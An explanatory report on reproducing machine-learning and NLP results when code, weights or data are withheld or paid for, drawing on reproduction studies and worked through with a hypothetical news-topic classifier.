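# Reproducing machine-learning and NLP methods when the code, models or data are withheld, restricted or paid

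## What reproduction means when code, models or data are missing

In machine learning, where programs learn a task from examples, a reproduction is an attempt by other people to obtain the results that a study reported. Nearly everything in such an experiment is a computer file, so reproduction should be easy when the files can be copied. But often the files are missing, belong to somebody else, or cost money.

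Suppose a researcher has written a program that sorts news articles by topic and wants to show that it beats a published program, called the baseline. The baseline's authors reported its accuracy but never posted their code, so the researcher has to try to match that figure using the paper alone. They trained and tested the baseline on a newswire archive that a publisher licenses for a fee. The baseline also relies on a large language model that its owner keeps on its own servers. Outsiders pay for each request they send to the model through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests and receive answers. The contract may also contain a benchmarking clause, which forbids or limits testing the product or publishing the results.

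Reproduction studies mostly exclude cases like this. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to reproduce 100 papers from NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It counted anything behind a paywall, a sign-up form or a permission request as unavailable, and excluded papers that depended on paid APIs. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) selected 30 highly cited AI papers to reproduce by hand, then dropped eight because the data or hardware was practically impossible to get. These choices are reasonable for studies with a budget, but they mean that published success rates describe papers that are easier to reproduce than the news classifier.

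### The parts of a method

The researcher lacks more than the code. A machine-learning or NLP method consists of data, preprocessing, an architecture, a training procedure, weights and an evaluation script.

The data are the articles, their topic labels, and the division into a training set (from which the program learns) and a test set (on which its accuracy is measured). An accuracy figure applies to one particular test set, so a researcher without that set can get a similar number but cannot check the original. Having a dataset with the right name may not be enough either. Of the 22 papers that Gundersen and colleagues actually worked on, five described a dataset that did not match the version online, and four did not explain how the data had been divided. The team could not reproduce any of the papers with either problem, even in part. The sample is small, but no other problem that came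 up as often had such a low rate of reproduction.

Preprocessing is what researchers do to the data before training, such as stripping markup, shortening long articles or removing duplicates. Two people can start from the same archive and end up with different datasets. Even the order of the steps might matter. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) gives the example of two centring steps applied to images of handwritten digits, where swapping the steps might change the result.

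The architecture consists of the model's layers, their sizes and how they connect. Papers usually describe it only in outline, so the reader has to guess at sizes and small choices. The training procedure covers the quantity that the model learns to minimise, the settings that people choose by hand (hyperparameters), the rule for stopping, and the random numbers from which training starts. Those random numbers can greatly affect the result. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) cites an experiment by Pham and colleagues in which 16 otherwise identical training runs of one small network ended with accuracies from 8.6% to 99.0%. That looks like an extreme case. Gundersen and colleagues at least partly reproduced all four of the papers they found with unspecified random seeds. A missing seed probably prevents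 researchers from matching the exact results more often than it prevents them from reproducing the conclusion.

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. If they are not released, anyone reproducing the work has to pay to train the model again and will get somewhat different weights.

The evaluation script turns the model's predictions into the reported score, and it can hide choices that affect that score. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, describe authors who raised their scores by combining several models, or by averaging over altered copies of each test item, and barely mentioned it in the paper. They have also seen people leave difficult items out of the test. Without the script, readers may not be able to tell whether two figures called "accuracy" measure the same thing.

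Gundersen doubts that even a very careful paper could make up for what is missing, because written language is imprecise and conferences limit the length of papers. In the later replication study, 12 of the 22 papers described the implementation ambiguously.

### Rerunning, retraining, reimplementing and substituting

What the researcher can do depends on which parts are to hand:

- To rerun a method is to execute the original code, with the original weights, on the original data.
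- To retrain it is to run the original training code and produce new weights.
- To reimplement it is to write new code from the published description instead of using the original code.
- To substitute is to use an available dataset or model in place of one that is out of reach.

Salunkhe and colleagues sort their papers by the first three of these. Success falls as the agent has to rebuild more, with the best agent at each level reproducing 41%, 27% and 15% of the papers. They have no level for substitution because even their hardest papers use public data. Reproducing the news classifier requires reimplementing it and finding substitutes for the archive and the API if the researcher doesn't pay for them.

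These routes also test different things. A rerun shows that the authors' files produce the reported number. Gundersen sees "little if any value" in that when the second team simply runs the code on the same hardware, though using a different machine with different software does add something. Retraining tests whether the number depended on one lucky run. Reimplementing tests whether the written description is complete enough to rebuild the method.

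Substituting for missing code, models or data changes the experiment. If a rebuilt news classifier scores four points below the original figure on a free corpus, the corpus might be harder, the new code might have a bug, or the original figure might have been too high. The score alone is not enough to tell which of these explains the gap.

### "Reproducibility" and "replicability"

Researchers use "reproducibility" and "replicability" inconsistently. Desai and colleagues, following a survey by Barba, describe three usages. Some researchers treat the terms as interchangeable. Others use "reproducibility" for regenerating results from the original data and code, and "replicability" for reaching similar findings with new data. Still others swap those two meanings. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) lists reproducibility, replicability and generalizability without defining them.

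Definitions of reproduction that require the original materials work badly when those materials are missing. Desai and colleagues describe how Patil and colleagues had this trouble with their own definition. In one case, the original data and code were incomplete or wrong, so a second team wrote new code and got the original results. This did not count as a reproduction under the definition that Patil and colleagues had just proposed.

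Gundersen avoids the problem with a broader definition, under which a result is reproducible if independent investigators can reach the same conclusions from whatever documentation the first team shared. He does not distinguish reproducibility from replication. This report also uses "reproduction" broadly, to mean an attempt by other people to obtain a study's reported results, with or without its original materials.

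That leaves open how close the match has to be, and Gundersen distinguishes three degrees of reproducibility. If the rebuilt news classifier gives every article the same label as the original, the outcome is reproducible. If the labels differ but analyzing them the same way leads to the same conclusion, the analysis is reproducible. If the analysis also differs but the conclusion still holds, only the interpretation is reproducible.

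### What the authors released

A paper's release level describes which of the paper, code, data and trained weights the authors made available. Gundersen sorts reproductions into four types by the documentation available. The last row below adds a case that his types don't cover.

| Type | Code | Data | What is left to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Description | no | no | Reimplement, and collect or substitute data |
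| R2 Code | yes | no | Run the original code on substitute data |
| R3 Data | no | yes | Reimplement, and test on the original data |
| R4 Experiment | yes | yes | Rerun if the weights are available, otherwise retrain |
| Weights only | at most the code for using the model | no | Test the model as it stands |

The more the original researchers share, the easier their work is to reproduce. But success at R1 supports a conclusion more strongly than success at R4, because confirming the conclusion with new code and new data shows that it doesn't depend on one program or one dataset. Success at R1 is also much harder to achieve, and a failure there is hard to interpret.

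In practice the boundaries are less clear than in the table. Gundersen and colleagues classified R2 papers as R1, since they could attempt neither without the data. They treated code released only as a compiled program, which nobody can read, as missing. The scheme also has no category for material available for a fee, so the news classifier is R1 for a student without funds and R3 for a laboratory that buys the licence.

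It is safer to name the materials than to give a label's number, because other people number in the opposite direction. Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel (2026), in *From Guidelines to Practice*, use "R1" for an exact rerun with the same code and data. The survey *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023) lists an older three-step scale on which R1 shares the most and R3 shares only the method.

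Gundersen's types cover text, code and data, but have no separate category for model weights. This gap was small in 2020 but is large now that companies release many language models as "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download the weights but the training data and code may be secret. Most of the models that people loosely call "open source" are of this kind, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with code for running them but not for training them.

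With open weights, the researcher can repeat an evaluation on the same model, even a year later. But outsiders cannot find out where the weights came from. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) points out that they cannot even verify that the training procedure a developer disclosed is the one that produced the weights. If the news classifier's test articles were in the language model's training data, the reported accuracy is too high, and there may be no way to check.

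A model labelled "open source" may still lack public training data, because the Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition requires the training code and the weights but accepts a detailed description of the data in place of the data. Critics at the Software Freedom Conservancy object that an equivalent dataset is not the original one. Some developers release everything, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) gives the OLMo models of the research institute Ai2 as an example. Even then, a retrained model will usually differ slightly from the released one because ordinary training is not deterministic, as *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains.

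Closed models are the most restricted case. Their owners do not release the weights, and outsiders can use the models only through the owner's service, if at all. Gundersen and colleagues warn that experiments on such models could be almost impossible to reproduce independently, and that outsiders cannot trace what caused an effect.

### Why authors withhold materials

Researchers sometimes withhold code for mundane reasons. Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, point to the pressure to publish quickly, which leaves little time for cleaning up code. Sometimes the person who wrote it has left. Hicsonmez and colleagues accept neither excuse. They argue that if the software is a mess, the results may be too, and that tidying it is part of the job, even for an intern on a short contract. A better reply is that the tidying hardly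 matters. Gundersen and colleagues found that poorly documented or incomplete code was not associated with failure to reproduce the results, as long as readable code had been shared at all, so authors who are short of time could post what they have.

Commercial value is harder to dismiss as a reason for withholding work. A company that paid for the work may not want to hand it to competitors, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats this as a legitimate reason, provided that developers are precise about what they do release. Hicsonmez and colleagues counter that if the paper contains enough for others to reimplement the method, secrecy delays competitors only a little, and if it does not, the paper has little scientific value. This argument seems right for code but is weaker for a private corpus or a training run that costs millions of dollars, since even a complete description supplies neither.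 Hicsonmez and colleagues note that the usual compromise is to release the weights and the code for using them, perhaps under a binding licence.

Researchers often have no right to share their material because of privacy or copyright. Semmelrock and colleagues cite a review of 257 studies in radiomics, which extracts measurements from medical scans, where only 16 had shared their data or used public data. Privacy may partly explain this, as may a lack of incentive. Momeni and colleagues report that social-media platforms such as Twitter have typically let researchers share only the identifiers of posts. Sharing a text is also legally risky when its copyright status is unclear or differs between countries, and *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) lists this risk among the main obstacles to open data. Gundersen and colleagues, who otherwise argue for openness, concede that privacy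 makes some withholding unavoidable.

Authors sometimes withhold more than these reasons justify. A licence on a newswire archive does not prevent them from publishing their preprocessing code, and often does not prevent them from publishing a list of the article numbers in the test set.

The last reason for restricting access to a model is that someone could use it to do harm. The NeurIPS (2026) conference handbook asks that high-risk models be released with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. But *If open source is to win, it must go public* argues that outside researchers cannot verify a developer's safety claims without the training data and the later training steps.

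Two proposals aim to change what authors release by default. Gundersen and colleagues would have authors justify anything they withhold, and a poor reason could lead to rejection. Hicsonmez and colleagues would accept less than full release, asking for the experiment logs, the model's raw predictions and the script that scores them. They admit that authors could forge these files, but readers could still find honest mistakes in the scoring. The news classifier's authors, for example, could publish its predicted labels without revealing any articles.

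### What NeurIPS asks of authors

Conference rules are milder than either proposal. NeurIPS (2026) rejects any submission that lacks its checklist, but does not require code. In one checklist item, authors state whether they disclose everything needed to reproduce the main results, even if they do not provide code and data, and reviewers will view a "No" unfavorably. In the next, authors state whether they provide open access to the data and code. They may answer "No" with a short justification, and reviewers may not reject a paper merely for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. In its handbook, NeurIPS asks authors who submit code that others cannot run to explain why. Possible reasons include special hardware or a paid software library, but the library must not contain the algorithm that the authors claim as their contribution.

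For a new model, NeurIPS asks for a way to either access it or rebuild it, such as an open dataset or instructions for constructing one. Access to a closed model may be limited, for example to registered users, but other researchers should have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results".

The checklist's requirement of "some path" is easy to meet. The news classifier paper could describe the training in full, answer "No" on code, explain that a publisher owns the archive, and give the API as the path. That would plausibly be enough, but the researcher would still have to write the code, buy the archive and pay for every request.

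## Checking what can be obtained and how likely success is

A paper can meet its conference's rules and still leave out most of what a reproduction needs, so the first step is to find out what exists. Searching takes little effort compared with rebuilding a method. The search should cover each experiment separately, because authors often release enough to repeat only some of the experiments in a paper.

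### Searching for code and data

Gundersen and colleagues searched for code in a fixed order. They looked for a link in the article, then searched the web for the name of the study, with and without the word "github", and finally checked the main authors' web pages. A slightly longer version of that search goes like this:

1. Read the whole paper for links, including footnotes and appendices. Hicsonmez and colleagues searched full texts and found public code for about half of the 2024 papers at three conferences. An earlier team that looked only at abstracts found it for 20%.
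2. Check the supplementary material and the paper's page on the conference site. Some authors attach code to their submission, and ICML's proceedings list software links.
3. Check the authors' own pages and any project page for the paper, which will often link to the repository.
4. Search code hosts such as GitHub and GitLab, and Hugging Face for weights and datasets, using the method's name, the paper's title and the authors' names.
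5. Look for third-party versions. Gundersen and colleagues accepted a repository as original only if it explicitly mentioned being part of the study or if one of the authors maintained it. Anything else is another person's reading of the paper, and may contain that person's mistakes.
6. Write to the authors.

A paper's code link may lead to a missing or incomplete repository. Hicsonmez and colleagues used a program to download repositories for the 2025 papers from five conferences. It failed on about 30% of the repositories it tried, mostly because the address no longer worked, but sometimes because the program had picked the wrong link. About a fifth of the downloaded repositories had neither training nor test code. Some held only a short introductory file, and it is easy to find ones that have displayed "code coming soon" for over a year.

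It may also be that no one tried the code before publication. As area chairs for recent computer-vision conferences, Hicsonmez and colleagues handled 74 submissions, of which 16 came with code. Those 16 received 48 reviews, and only two reviewers mentioned the code, to say that they appreciated the effort. A repository's open issues are a better guide to whether the code works, since users post there when the installation fails or the numbers don't match. But few users report problems, so an empty list is only weak evidence that the code works.

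Datasets need a closer look than code. Gundersen and colleagues assumed they had the right dataset if its name matched, or if the paper and the hosting page cited the same article. The mismatched datasets described earlier show how this loose test can go wrong. For the news classifier, the researcher could compare the total number of articles, the number per topic and the range of dates with the figures in the paper. Recording the date and version of everything downloaded also helps, because repositories change and disappear.

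### How often authors share code and weights

Hicsonmez and colleagues examined 55,377 papers accepted at five machine-learning and computer-vision conferences from 2021 to 2025. Their program extracted the links from each paper, used a small language model to select the one most likely to lead to the code, and downloaded the repository. The language model then classified whether the repository contained training code, test code and weights. The team adjusted the model's instructions until its output matched a human's answers on 100 papers, so they had no separate sample for measuring its errors, but they think it slightly overcounts.

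The percentages below are their counts divided by the number of papers they examined. Each cell lists the figures for 2021, 2024 and 2025. ICCV takes place every other year, so its middle figure is for 2023.

| Conference | Training or test code | Training code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 39, 46, 44 | 37, 43, 39 | 25, 29, 26 |
| ICCV | 42, 48, 41 | 40, 46, 35 | 28, 30, 25 |
| ICLR | 48, 53, 53 | 47, 49, 47 | 19, 22, 23 |
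| ICML | 31, 44, 44 | 30, 41, 39 | 11, 16, 16 |
| NeurIPS | 38, 51, 49 | 37, 47, 36 | 14, 21, 17 |

Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a marked decline in 2025 at all five conferences, but their counts show this only for training code. The share of papers with code of any kind stayed flat at ICLR and ICML, fell by about two points at CVPR and NeurIPS, and fell sharply only at ICCV.

Even the fall in training code may be partly an artefact of timing. It was largest at ICCV and NeurIPS, which took place in October and December 2025. Hicsonmez and colleagues collected citation counts in January 2026. If they downloaded the repositories around then, authors at those two conferences had only weeks or months to post their code.

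Another problem with the NeurIPS figures is that the program probably mistook other links for code, perhaps ones in the checklist that every NeurIPS paper now includes. It picked out a code link in 96% of the 2025 papers, up from 73% in 2023, and 41% of those links failed to download. Since it looked for at most one repository per paper, a wrong pick could make it miss the real one. CVPR, which met in June, had no such jump in failed downloads, but its share of papers with training code still fell by more than four percentage points, so some of the decline is probably real.

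For a recent paper at one of these conferences, the chance of finding some code is about one in two, training code about two in five, and weights about one in five. Most papers therefore cannot simply be rerun, even though papers with code get about twice as many citations on average. None of the five conferences specialises in NLP, but Gundersen and colleagues cite a count by Magnusson and colleagues, based on NLP conference checklists, in which 46% of authors said they would release their code.

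### Asking the authors

If the search fails, the researcher can write to the authors, but many will not answer. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to repeat human evaluations in NLP, in which people judge a system's output. Reiter's *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws* reports that the team identified 116 candidate papers from ACL and TACL, a leading NLP conference and journal. None of the papers contained enough information to repeat the experiment, so the team wrote to the corresponding authors. It received no reply for 71 papers (61%). It received replies for the other 45 (39%), but got the information it needed for only 15 papers (13% of the 116).

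That 13% is not a figure for NLP papers in general, because human evaluations depend on details that code would not fully supply, such as how the authors recruited and instructed the judges. But the reply rate is not unusual. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025), in *The reliability of replications*, cite a study of more than a thousand papers based on a large European social survey, in which 38% of authors shared their code on request.

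Getting the information can also reveal that the experiment is not worth repeating. Belz and colleagues chose six experiments and found flaws in five, and Reiter adds that a partner later found flaws in the sixth. The flaws included bugs in code, mistakes in randomisation, and published results that disagreed with the data. All six experiments came from authors who had been willing to help and were presumably at least as careful as other authors. Authors rarely correct such errors in public. TACL told Reiter that it had published one correction to experimental results between 2013 and 2022, so the absence of a correction is poor evidence that a result is sound.

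Reproduction seems more likely to succeed when a paper's authors reply to inquiries. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reimplement the methods in 255 papers without looking at the authors' code, and succeeded with 162 (63.5%). He contacted authors about 50 papers and received replies about 26. He reproduced 22 of those 26 (85%), but only one of the 24 papers whose authors did not reply.

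Raff reproduced 23 of the 50 papers whose authors he contacted (46%) and 139 of the other 205 (68%). He probably wrote to authors mostly when he was stuck, so the 50 papers were already harder than average. He did not measure an increase in success from contacting authors, but later papers have interpreted his results that way. Gundersen and colleagues write that Raff saw an increase from 63.5% to 84% after contacting authors, and Hicsonmez and colleagues write that reproducibility increases to 85% when authors help.

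It is hard to tell how much the replies themselves helped. They may have supplied a missing detail, but authors who answer email may also write better papers, and Raff suggests that getting a reply could have made him more motivated. Whatever the reason, getting no reply is a bad sign for a researcher who is already stuck. It might be worth writing to every author before giving up. Raff did this and got replies for 52% of the papers he asked about, whereas Belz and colleagues wrote to the corresponding authors and got replies for 39%, though the two samples also differ in other ways.

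### What outputs and logs can verify

An author who refuses to send code may still agree to send smaller files. Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that these take little effort to provide, because anyone who trained a model almost certainly kept logs, and anyone who reported a score must have had predictions and a script to score them. Logs also rarely raise privacy or licensing problems. The table lists what to ask for, using the news classifier as the example.

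| Request | What it can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System outputs: the predicted topic for each test article, with the article's number | Whether the reported score follows from the predictions, and whether any articles are missing | How the authors produced the predictions |
| Evaluation script, with the correct labels | How the authors computed the score | Everything that happened before scoring |
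| Data splits: the article numbers in the training and test sets | Whether the sets overlap, and whether a rebuilt classifier faces the same test | Whether the authors kept to these splits |
| Training logs | Whether the training matches the description | Whether the logs are genuine, and whether the data contain leaks |

Suppose the test set has 8,000 articles and the paper reports an accuracy of 92%. The researcher runs the script on the predictions and gets 92%, but the file has only 7,600 lines. The classifier labelled 6,992 of these articles correctly. If the authors left out 400 difficult articles that the classifier would have mislabelled, its accuracy on the full test set is only 87.4%. The researcher can't tell from the file why the articles are missing, but can ask the authors why they left out those 400.

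Checks like this are quick. Hicsonmez and colleagues asked five experienced reviewers to check two evaluation scripts. The shorter script, which used only public libraries, took them about five minutes on average, and the longer one, which had a custom measure, took 45 minutes to an hour.

Logs can be checked against a paper's description of its training. Hicsonmez and colleagues want them to include the size of the dataset, the number of parameters, processor use, an estimate of the computation, the training settings, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) over time, and the final scores. Suppose the news classifier paper reports training on 40,000 articles in batches of 32, with five passes through the whole set, which should take 6,250 steps. If the log shows 7,500 steps, the model went through 48,000 articles on each pass, which equals the training set plus the 8,000 test articles.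 The model may have been trained on the test data. There could also be an innocent explanation, such as 8,000 extra training articles that the paper didn't mention, but the researcher would want to know the reason before trying to match the score.

Well-labelled training curves can also show that the authors picked the best of several saved versions of the model. If they chose it by its test scores, the reported figure is too high, which may explain some results that nobody else can match.

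These checks don't rule out every problem. A log can look normal when copies of the test articles are hidden in the training data. Predictions can come from a program that looks up the right answer by the article's number, which Hicsonmez and colleagues call "lookup cheating". They add that AI now makes logs and outputs easy to forge. A researcher can at least check that the final score in the log matches the one recomputed from the predictions, since a careless forger might not make the two agree.

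The files also help in choosing which result to reproduce. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe papers whose basic method is fully reproducible on a public dataset, but whose score on a benchmark with hidden answers depends on undisclosed tricks. In such cases, the public result is the better target, even if the benchmark score is more impressive.

### Success without the authors' code

Raff's study gives the best-known estimate of how often someone can rebuild a method from its paper. Between 2012 and 2017, he attempted 255 papers dating from 1984 to 2017. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He was lenient about speed, accepting a measured speedup of 300 times when the paper reported 700. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10% of the originals. He excluded any paper whose code he had seen before he managed to reproduce it.

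Raff's 63.5% estimate is now mostly of historical interest. At least 213 of the papers needed only a 2019 desktop computer. Raff had access to a computing cluster but could not reproduce any of the ten papers that required one. He also worked alone, often for a software library he was writing, so he started with well-known algorithms that others had already explained in lecture notes. Gundersen and colleagues think his estimate is probably too high, partly because his experience with one method would have helped him with the next. He was also persistent, working on one paper on and off for four and a half years.

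The features associated with success are perhaps more useful than the overall rate. Raff reproduced 72% of the papers that fully specified their hyperparameters (or how the authors chose them), and 38% of those that did not. He graded each paper's readability by how many times he had to read it before he had an almost complete implementation. He reproduced all 45 papers that took one reading and 14 of the 75 that took six or more. That grade partly measures how hard the reimplementation was, so its link to the outcome is unsurprising, but a researcher can still treat repeated readings as a warning. Someone on a sixth reading of the news classifier paper who still has gaps in the code should probably write to the authors or choose another baseline.

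Raff reproduced 68% of the papers with released code and 59% of the others, a difference that was not significant. Because he never looked at the code, this suggests only that authors who release code do not write much clearer papers, not that the code is useless.

Raff also reproduced 24 of the 41 papers (59%) that used no public data, compared with 65% of the rest. Gundersen and colleagues point out that it is unclear what data he used for his tests, so the 59% may not apply to the news classifier, whose archive is behind a licence. Different data may be enough to confirm that one method beats another, but not to match a particular accuracy figure.

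### How much difference code and data make

Gundersen and colleagues used the authors' code when they could find it. They started with 30 papers, the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. Of the 22 left after the eight exclusions, seven had public code and data, and 15 had public data but no public code. The team spent at most 40 hours on each paper and did not contact the authors.

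They called a paper a success if every experiment they completed matched the paper's numbers or supported its conclusion, and a partial success if only some did.

| Available | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data (7 papers) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only (15 papers) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Counting partial successes, they reproduced six of the seven papers with code and data (86%) and five of the 15 with only data (33%). Overall they reproduced half of the papers they attempted, or 37% of the original 30.

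These figures come from the version published at the AAAI conference in 2025, which is the version to cite. The abstract of the earlier preprint gives the same totals, but its results table does not match them. In the table, Gundersen and colleagues label one paper a success, nine partial successes and seven failures. They label one paper a failure even though every experiment they completed matched the original results.

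The difference between 86% and 33% is large, but it comes from only 22 papers. Fisher's exact test measures how likely chance alone is to produce a split at least this lopsided. Seven papers can be chosen from 22 in 170,544 ways, and 5,412 of these (3.2%) include at least six of the 11 papers that the team reproduced. Counting equally lopsided splits in the opposite direction raises the probability to about 6%, so the difference is not quite significant at the usual 5% level.

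The difference is much clearer when only full successes are counted, at five of seven against one of 15 (p-value about 0.004). But the label depends on how many experiments the team finished. One paper with code counted as a success after the team completed one of its ten experiments. Another, without code, counted as only a partial success although the team completed all 46 experiments and matched the results of 34.

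Counting experiments instead of papers reverses the order. Judging by the published percentages, the team matched about 20 of the 45 experiments they completed for papers with code (44%), and 41 of 74 for papers without it (55%). This comparison isn't very reliable either, because a single paper dominates the count in each group. Code probably helps a lot, as one would expect, but this study doesn't show how much.

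Other teams have had less success even when they had the code and data. Gundersen and colleagues cite three studies in which researchers ran released experiments and could repeat 25%, 26% and 32% of them. The 25% comes from only eight NLP papers. In section 1's comparison of release levels, the best AI agent reproduced only 41% of papers when it had everything. The 86% is higher partly because it includes partial successes and because that team wrote missing code themselves.

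The seven papers with code and data also took eight to 40 hours each, and the team did not complete all the experiments in any of them. A researcher who needs one number from a paper can therefore plan on up to a week, but reproducing the whole paper could take much longer.

Gundersen and colleagues also recorded 20 types of problem and looked at which ones were associated with failure. The worst problems involved the data. Besides the papers with mismatched datasets or unexplained splits, described earlier, they failed to reproduce three of the four papers whose authors had not shared their preprocessed data, and the one paper that used an unspecified part of a dataset.

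To compare the problems, the team fitted a statistical model that predicted success or failure from all 20 types. It classified 91% of the papers correctly, but a high score was almost inevitable because there were only 22 papers and the team tested the model on the same ones they had used to fit it. Negative weights point to failure, and the model gave mismatched datasets −1.00 and unexplained splits −0.82. But it gave missing random seeds +0.88, which taken literally means that leaving out seeds makes success more likely. The weight is probably positive because the team could notice missing seeds only in papers with code, which did better anyway.

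The model is therefore weak evidence about any single problem. A better reason to put the data first is that an accuracy figure applies to only one test set, so the list of test articles may be the most valuable thing the news classifier's authors could send.

Gundersen and colleagues could not rule out that authors who share code also do more careful work. Breznau and colleagues avoided that problem by having many teams reproduce the same study, a 2014 paper on immigration and support for social policy, and randomly choosing which teams got the code. One group of 39 teams received the paper and its original code, while the other 46 teams received a rewritten description without the code. Both groups had the same survey data.

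Teams with code matched the original on both the direction of the effect and whether it was statistically significant for 95.7% of the estimates, compared with 89.3% for teams without code. The gap was much wider for numerical values: teams with code came within 1% of the original for 76.9% of the estimates, and teams without it for 48.1%. Among the teams with code, 61.5% came within 1% on at least 95% of their estimates, but only three of the 46 teams without code did.

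The experiment probably overstates the effect of code alone, because the group without code also lacked the original paper. Its teams knew only the direction and significance of the findings, so they had no numbers to check their work against. More teams dropped out of the group with code (11, compared with three from the other group), which may have left it with more determined teams. The task was also a statistical analysis with no neural network to train, so the exact percentages do not carry over to machine learning.

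The reasons for the mismatches probably apply here too. Many teams without code made reasonable choices that differed from the original ones, such as whether to count someone who helps in a family business as employed, or when to drop people with missing answers. A team rebuilding the news classifier would have to make similar choices about articles with two topics or no text.

Teams that had the original code still made simple mistakes. Some copied a line and forgot to change the variable name, or pasted the wrong results into the form. Of these 39 teams, 15 fell short of the 95% mark for exact matches. When a rebuilt method misses its target, the researcher should check for such mistakes before blaming the paper.

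## Rewriting a method from its published description

When the search finds no usable code, the researcher has to write the program from the paper. Suppose the researcher has paid for the news archive and the API and lacks only the news classifier's code. The paper describes the method in a few pages, but a program needs a value for every setting, including many that the paper doesn't mention.

### The order of work

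The researcher should first choose a single reported figure for the rebuild to match and decide how close counts as a match. People who decide this afterwards judge the same gap differently. Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, describe four teams that tried to reproduce the same essay-grading program in 2020. All four reported similarly large deviations from the original, but only one concluded that its reproduction had failed.

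The tolerance should allow for chance. Suppose the target is 92% accuracy on 8,000 test articles, but the list of articles is unpublished, so the researcher draws a new test set at random. The standard error of each score is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 8,000), or 0.30 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such scores is 0.43 points. About one perfect rebuild in 20 would therefore miss the target by more than 0.84 points, even without variation from the random numbers used in training. A tolerance of one point seems reasonable here, while 0.2 points would reject most perfect rebuilds.

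The next step is to list every decision the paper leaves open. One way to do this is to write a skeleton of the program with a named setting for each choice and no default values, so that it cannot run until someone fills in every setting. Small choices belong on the list too. Belz and colleagues report that NLP results have depended to a surprising degree on the threshold for ignoring rare words, the treatment of ties, and whether the program ignores capitalization.

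To fill gaps in the description, the researcher can look in the appendix, the papers cited for each component, the same authors' earlier code, and other people's code for related methods. If a detail is still missing, the researcher can follow convention, such as the default settings of the software library that the authors used. Those defaults should come from the version that was current when the experiments were run.

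It is safer to write the evaluation before the model, because a mistake in the evaluation makes every later result misleading. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (Chen, Belouadi and Eger, 2022) examined four metrics that grade machine translations and other generated text. Researchers judge such metrics by how well their grades correlate with human ratings. In one case, the original evaluation used the wrong column of a data file instead of the human ratings, which inflated the scores by 5 points. Anyone who rebuilt that metric and evaluated it correctly would have scored below the published result and looked for a bug in their own code.

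An evaluation script is easy to test on predictions whose score is already known. If a dummy classifier gives every article the most common topic, its accuracy should equal that topic's share of the test set. If the authors have sent their predictions, the script should return the reported 92%. Running a simple baseline from the same results table also helps, if its code is public. If the baseline's score matches the one in the table, the data and the script are probably right.

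A researcher can check each part of the rewritten model against a number in the paper. Suppose the classifier represents each of 20,000 words by 100 numbers, averages these over the article, and passes the average through one hidden layer to choose among 20 topics. The paper gives the total number of weights as 2.06 million but not the width of the hidden layer. A width of 256 would give 2.03 million and a width of 512 would give 2.06 million, so 512 is the better guess. The researcher can also check the loss before training. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it should be near 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20, because an untrained model gives each topic about the same probability.

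Every guess goes into a log, with its source and the alternatives. For the news classifier, part of the log might look like this:

| Decision | Guess | Source of the guess | Alternatives to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the hidden layer | 512 | Reported number of weights | None |
| Maximum article length | 512 words | Earlier paper by the same authors | 256 words, or no limit |
| Articles with two topics | Keep the first topic | Related code | Drop them |
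| Learning rate | 0.001 | Library default | 0.0003 and 0.003 |
| Which saved model to test | The last one | None | The best on validation articles |

The last step is to vary the guesses that might matter. Trying three values for each of six guesses in every combination takes 729 training runs, while changing one guess at a time takes 13. Changing one at a time misses settings that matter only in combination, but it usually shows which guesses to test further. Guesses about the data are a good place to start, because data problems often accompanied failure in the study by Gundersen and colleagues.

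The researcher should choose between guesses by their accuracy on validation articles, which are set aside from training, rather than by how close they come to the paper's 92%. Someone with enough settings to adjust can make an incorrect program reach 92%. One safeguard is to pick a second number from the paper, ignore it during tuning, and compare it with the rebuild's result only at the end.

### Three kinds of unstated knowledge

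In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort the decisions a paper leaves out by what a programmer would need to settle them. They borrow the classification from Harry Collins, who studied how scientists reproduce each other's experiments.

Relational knowledge is what authors leave out because they assume readers know the earlier work. The code of cited papers can supply it. For example, the recommendation system PGL links each product to the products most similar to it. Of two related systems, FREEDOM computes such links once, while LATTICE updates them during training. Li and colleagues' software compared the papers and chose FREEDOM's version, which PGL's official code also uses.

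Somatic knowledge comes from practice and is hard to put into words. The programmer has to run the code and watch what happens. For example, a training schedule may look sensible, but the loss may stop falling after a few hundred steps. An experienced programmer would recognise the pattern and change the schedule.

Collective knowledge is the set of habits a field shares, such as the usual range for a setting or a standard way of preparing the data. One paper and its citations may not reveal these habits, so the programmer has to compare many implementations. For recommendation systems that use images and text, for example, Li and colleagues' software learned to normalise the graph of links between items.

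Li and colleagues built an AI agent with a separate component for each kind of knowledge and tested it on 40 papers about recommendation, time series and graphs. They ran the agent's code and the official code on two datasets per paper, and measured the gap as the difference between the two scores divided by the larger one. The average gap was 10.04%, compared with 34.72% for the best earlier agent. This is a relative reduction of 71%, or 24.68 percentage points, which the abstract reports as an improvement of 24.68%.

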